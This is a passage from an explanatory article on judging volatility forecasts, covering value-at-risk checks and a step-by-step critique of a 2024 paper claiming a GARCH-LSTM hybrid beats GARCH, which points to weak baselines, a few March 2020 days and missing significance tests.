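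The sorting variable also mixes the forecast with the implied volatility. If options with high implied volatility tend to be too expensive, even a crude forecast produces a profitable sort. The evidence for a model is therefore the difference between its portfolio's daily returns and those of the HAR portfolio, which a DM test can assess. Finally, the forecasts cover one day, while the options' prices reflect volatility over their remaining life of at least ten trading days.

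#### Value at risk

If a bank's 1 per cent value at risk is correct, losses should exceed it on average on 5 days in 500, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If returns are normal and the volatility forecast is 10 per cent too low every day, the expected number is 9, which is still within two standard deviations of 5. Counting exceedances over two years is therefore a weak way to compare volatility models. A researcher should also check that exceedances do not cluster, because a constant forecast can have the right total while all its exceedances fall in one crisis.

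These checks test the volatility forecast together with an assumption about the shape of the return distribution. With normal returns, the 1 per cent value at risk is 2.33 times the volatility. If returns follow a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the right multiple is 2.57. A bank that still uses 2.33 will see exceedances on about 1.5 per cent of days if its volatility forecast is exactly right, and on the expected 1 per cent if the forecast is 10 per cent too high. Patton and Sheppard make the same objection to judging forecasts by option pricing errors, which depend on the pricing formula. They add that someone committed to a particular formula may reasonably want the forecast that works best with it, even if another is closer to the true variance.

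Choosing the portfolio with the lowest variance needs fewer assumptions. The researcher uses each model's forecasts of variances and covariances to set the portfolio's weights, then runs a DM test on the squared returns of the resulting portfolios. The true variances and covariances give the lowest expected variance, whatever the shape of the distribution. However, many different forecasts lead to the same weights. A model whose forecasts are all double the true values chooses the same portfolio as one that gets them right, so the researcher also needs a direct score such as QLIKE.

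## One published comparison checked step by step

Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that a hybrid of GARCH and an LSTM forecast the volatility of seven stock indices better than either model alone, as measured by R-squared, MSE and MAE. Their paper gives enough detail to check much of this without rerunning any code. Most of the hybrid's advantage over GARCH could come from how they fitted GARCH, and on the S&P 500 it could come from a single day in March 2020.

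### A network trained mostly to copy GARCH

The hybrid is an LSTM that takes in 90 past squared deviations of the daily return, like the plain LSTM described in the first section. Only the training loss is different. For each training day it is

loss = λ (x − y)² + (1 − λ) (x − g)²

where x is the network's forecast, y is the day's squared deviation and g is the GARCH forecast for that day. Xu and colleagues borrowed the idea from physics-informed neural networks, which pay a penalty during training when their output breaks a known physical equation. They set λ to 0.01, so copying GARCH accounts for 99 per cent of the weight in the loss. They also trained a version with λ = 0, which learns only from GARCH's forecasts.

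Expanding the squares gives

loss = (x − [λy + (1 − λ)g])² + λ(1 − λ)(y − g)²

The network cannot change the last term, so the hybrid is an ordinary network trained on a blended target. If GARCH forecast 1.2 and the outcome was 4, the blended target is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.228. A network that learned this target perfectly would move each GARCH forecast 1 per cent of the way towards the best possible forecast. This would remove only about 2 per cent of GARCH's avoidable squared error. Any larger gain must come from the network not copying GARCH exactly.

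### The published results

The daily data run from 1992 to 2022. Xu and colleagues trained on the data from before June 2013 and tested on the rest, which is a proper chronological split. They compared the hybrid with GARCH, two other GARCH variants, the plain LSTM and the network with λ = 0.

The hybrid's MSE was 4.2 per cent lower than GARCH's on the S&P 500 and 1.8 per cent lower on the Hang Seng index of Hong Kong shares (5.721 against 5.823). But its MAE on the Hang Seng was 3.4 per cent higher than GARCH's (1.154 against 1.116), which contradicts the paper's claim that the hybrid is always better.

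The Hang Seng reversal is probably weak evidence about which model forecast the variance better. When the target is squared daily deviations, MAE favors forecasts well below the variance, so GARCH may have had the lower MAE only because it forecast lower values on ordinary days. Multiplying each model's forecasts by a constant chosen using data from before 2013 would test this explanation.

### Two metrics, one piece of evidence

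R-squared is one minus the MSE divided by the variance of the target, so dividing a model's MSE by one minus its R-squared gives that variance. On the S&P 500, the result is about 23.5 for GARCH, the plain LSTM and the hybrid. Because MSE and R-squared rank models the same way on the same data, only 14 of the 21 comparisons between the hybrid and GARCH (seven indices, three metrics) are distinct.

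The two other GARCH variants give slightly different numbers, so Xu and colleagues may have scored them on slightly different days, for example because the fitting procedure failed on some dates. Leaving out 100 calm days would raise the number by about 4 per cent, while leaving out the worst day of 2020 would lower it by more than a third, so the variants' scores almost certainly include that day. Still, small differences in MSE between these variants and the other models are not a reliable basis for comparison.

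### Four days in March 2020

The target is each day's squared deviation, and its variance of 23.5 depends heavily on a few days. The S&P 500 fell by 9.51 per cent on 12 March 2020, rose by 9.29 per cent the next day, fell by 11.98 per cent on 16 March and rose by 9.38 per cent on 24 March. The square of 11.98 is 143.5, while the average squared return in the test period is a little over 1.

The test period has at most about 2,400 trading days, so the outcomes' squared distances from their mean add up to at most 23.5 × 2,400 = 56,400. The four days contribute about 43,000 of this, or 76 per cent, and 16 March alone contributes 36 per cent. With log returns, the shares are 85 and 46 per cent. R-squared on this index therefore mostly measures how each model did on those four days.

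A slightly higher forecast on a single day could produce the hybrid's whole advantage. Even if GARCH's MSE were as high as 23.5, a reduction of 4.2 per cent would be 0.99 a day, or about 2,400 over the whole test. If GARCH forecast a variance of 40 for 16 March and the hybrid forecast 52 (volatilities of 6.3 and 7.2 per cent), the squared errors would be (143.5 − 40)² = 10,712 and (143.5 − 52)² = 8,372, a difference of 2,340. These two forecasts are invented, and the hybrid may instead have gained its advantage in many small steps. Finding out would require the daily forecasts, not just the average errors.

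Xu and colleagues report no test of significance. If the two models performed equally on every day but one, the Diebold–Mariano statistic would be almost exactly 1, far from significant, however long the test. The average difference would be D/n, where D is the difference on that one day and n is the number of days, and its standard error would also be about D/n.

The other indices provide less confirmation than they would if they moved independently. On 16 March 2020 the NASDAQ fell by 12.32 per cent, nearly the same as the S&P 500. A model whose forecast happened to be high that morning would probably have gained on both.

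### GARCH with 90 days of data

Each GARCH forecast came from the latest 90 returns, although estimating the model's three parameters reliably takes at least 500. The network's input also covers 90 days, but it learned its weights from about 5,400 training days. It could learn how bursts of volatility usually fade from 21 years of data, while GARCH had to estimate this again for each forecast from about four months.

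A rough calculation shows that this handicap could explain the result. Suppose the true variance is 1 and returns are normal, so a perfect forecast has an MSE of 2 against squared returns. If estimation errors make the GARCH forecast 30 per cent too high on half of the days and 30 per cent too low on the others, its MSE is 2.09. Removing those errors would lower the MSE by 4.3 per cent, about the size of the published gain on the S&P 500. Real returns have heavier tails, and if they followed a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the errors would have to be nearly 50 per cent to produce the same gain. Errors that large are possible, because a 90-day window that contains a crash can produce estimates at least this far off.

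The small percentage may reflect a useful improvement in the forecasts, but fitting GARCH to a few years of data would also correct most of the error and take almost no computation.

The paper's simulations support the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues generated artificial series from a GARCH equation, and GARCH had the best score on only about half of them. Because the target is noisy, GARCH would miss the best score on some series even with the right parameters, but missing it on about half suggests that 90 returns were too few to recover the parameters.

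The comparison also lacks simple baselines that suit a 90-day input. An exponentially weighted moving average with λ = 0.94 needs no fitting and puts 99.6 per cent of its weight on the latest 90 days. HAR works best with intraday data, but a researcher could run the same regression on daily squared deviations and fit it to the same 21 years of data as the network.

### The authors' own doubts

One of the two reservations Xu and colleagues raise about their results is that the metrics favour smooth forecasts. They do, but a good variance forecast is also much smoother than squared returns, as the section on the target showed. The reservation still matters because a network that has learned little more than the average level also scores fairly well on this target.

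The other is that the network with λ = 0 beat GARCH, although it had learned only from GARCH's forecasts. This is probably because it copied them imperfectly. Two 90-day windows with similar patterns of volatility can give quite different GARCH estimates, because a few unusual days shift the parameters. A network trained on thousands of windows cannot easily reproduce these erratic differences, so it learns roughly the average forecast for similar windows. If GARCH forecasts 0.7 after one window and 1.3 after a similar one, and the true variance is 1 in both cases, a network that forecasts 1 for both has removed the estimation error.

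The hybrid with λ = 0.01 is almost the same model, so averaging probably explains most of its advantage as well. An easy way to check this is to use GARCH forecasts from windows of 1,000 days or more. If the explanation is right, the advantage should shrink sharply, because the network then has much less estimation error to average away.

### The mixing weight and the number of runs

Xu and colleagues chose λ by comparing scores on the NASDAQ's test period, so the hybrid's result on the NASDAQ is not out-of-sample. The results on the other six indices are not fully out-of-sample either, because their test periods cover the same dates. A value that handled March 2020 well on the NASDAQ was likely to do so on the S&P 500. The resulting bias is probably small, since they chose only one number, but the gains it may have inflated are also small.

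They could have chosen λ on data from 2008 to mid-2013, which include a day when the S&P 500 rose 11.58 per cent. *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026), which combines GARCH with an LSTM, follows this kind of procedure. It sets aside a validation window within the training data and finds the number of passes through the data that gives the lowest error on that window. It then retrains the network on the whole training sample for that number of passes. Its network is also much smaller, with one layer of 32 units compared with three layers of 256.

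Xu and colleagues also do not report how much the scores varied between training runs, or whether the published scores are averages or the best of several runs. The distinction could matter because, in Sitaula and Opitz's experiments on the S&P 500, the best of 30 runs of a one-layer LSTM was expected to beat the average run by 4.2 per cent in MSE, the same as the hybrid's lead over GARCH. Sitaula and Opitz forecast the level of the index, so the match is a coincidence, but their result shows that luck in the starting weights can produce a gap of this size. By contrast, *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* gives separate scores for a single network and for the average of ten.

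### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

The only independent reimplementation of the hybrid so far appears to be in *garchai* (2026), an open-source Python library in which Merwan Roudane rebuilt models from 24 papers that combine GARCH with machine learning. Roudane reports that the conclusion about the hybrid reversed when he refitted GARCH every day instead of every ten days. Refitting more often changes both the baseline and the target that the network copies, so a reversal is consistent with the result depending on how GARCH was estimated.

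The library isn't an exact replication, because Roudane describes λ as the weight on the GARCH term, with λ = 0 giving a network trained on data alone, while Xu and colleagues define it the other way round. If the code matches Roudane's description, setting λ to 0.01 trains a network that fits mostly the noisy outcomes and hardly copies GARCH. Anyone using the library to check the 2024 results would need to correct this first.

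Wei, Yang and Cui (2025), in *Unified GARCH-Recurrent Neural Networks in Financial Volatility Forecasting*, put GARCH inside the network instead of in the loss. At each step, their model computes the GARCH(1,1) variance, multiplies it by a learned factor and adds it to the network's state. When the factor is zero, the model is an ordinary recurrent network. Training adjusts the GARCH parameters together with the network's weights, so the GARCH parameters no longer depend on 90 days of data. Wei and colleagues report lower errors than GARCH, earlier hybrids and a transformer on the S&P 500, the Dow Jones and the NASDAQ. Their evidence has some of the same weaknesses, since two of their four metrics are MSE and R-squared and the three indices move closely together. They do not discuss the 2024 hybrid, so their results neither confirm nor contradict it.

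*Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (2026) also keeps a GARCH-like equation but lets a network learn how much a shock of a given size should change the variance. Neural models assigned the highest probability to the actual returns in seven markets over the full test period. The researchers are more cautious than Xu and colleagues, reporting that the gains depend on the market, the period and the quantity being forecast.

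### Which claims survive

The results support only a narrow claim, that on the S&P 500 and the Hang Seng the hybrid's forecasts had a lower average squared error than those of a GARCH model fitted to 90 returns. It is unknown whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The claim that the hybrid is always better than GARCH is false, because its MAE on the Hang Seng was not lower.

The paper does not include a well-fitted GARCH model, so its broader claim, that combining GARCH with a network captures volatility better than either can alone, remains open. Its most useful finding may be the one about the network with λ = 0. This finding suggests that training a network on many noisy short-window estimates can reduce the noise in them, which could help with assets that have only a short history.

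### A rerun that would settle the rest

Someone with the daily forecasts could start by calculating QLIKE, running Diebold–Mariano tests for each index and repeating the scoring without the four days in March 2020, none of which requires training a model. If the hybrid's lead on the S&P 500 disappears without those days, the existing results provide little evidence that the hybrid forecasts that index better.

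The next step is to rerun the comparison with a stronger baseline. The rerun should fit GARCH and GJR-GARCH to at least 1,000 days of data, refit them daily and train the hybrid on these better forecasts. It should also include the moving average and the plain LSTM. Each network needs at least ten runs, with λ chosen on data from before June 2013. If the hybrid still beats GARCH, the network has learned something that the GARCH equation does not capture.

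The target should be realized variance from five-minute returns, with the overnight move handled as described in the section on the target, and HAR should be added to the baselines. *Linear and Nonlinear Econometric Models versus Machine-Learning Models* (Kılıç, 2026) provides a template. It compares forecasts for the S&P 500 and 40 American shares using QLIKE, Diebold–Mariano tests and model confidence sets. Its baselines include versions of HAR whose coefficients change between calm and turbulent periods, which gives them a simple form of the flexibility that people use neural networks to get.

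The simulated test also needs repeating, since it is the only one in which the true variance is known. *Nonparametric GARCH* (2026) fits each model to 8,000 simulated days, uses the next 100 to update its variance, and scores it on the following 1,900 against the true variance. GARCH should beat the hybrid on nearly every series generated by a GARCH equation. If it doesn't, the most likely cause is a coding error.

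Finally, the years since 2022 are a test period that nobody could have used to choose λ in 2024. They include 9 April 2025, when the S&P 500 rose by 9.52 per cent, and the falls of 4.36 and 3.70 per cent on 5 and 20 November 2026. The researcher would have to report the result with and without the April day, because its squared return of 91 could dominate the MSE as that of 16 March 2020 did.
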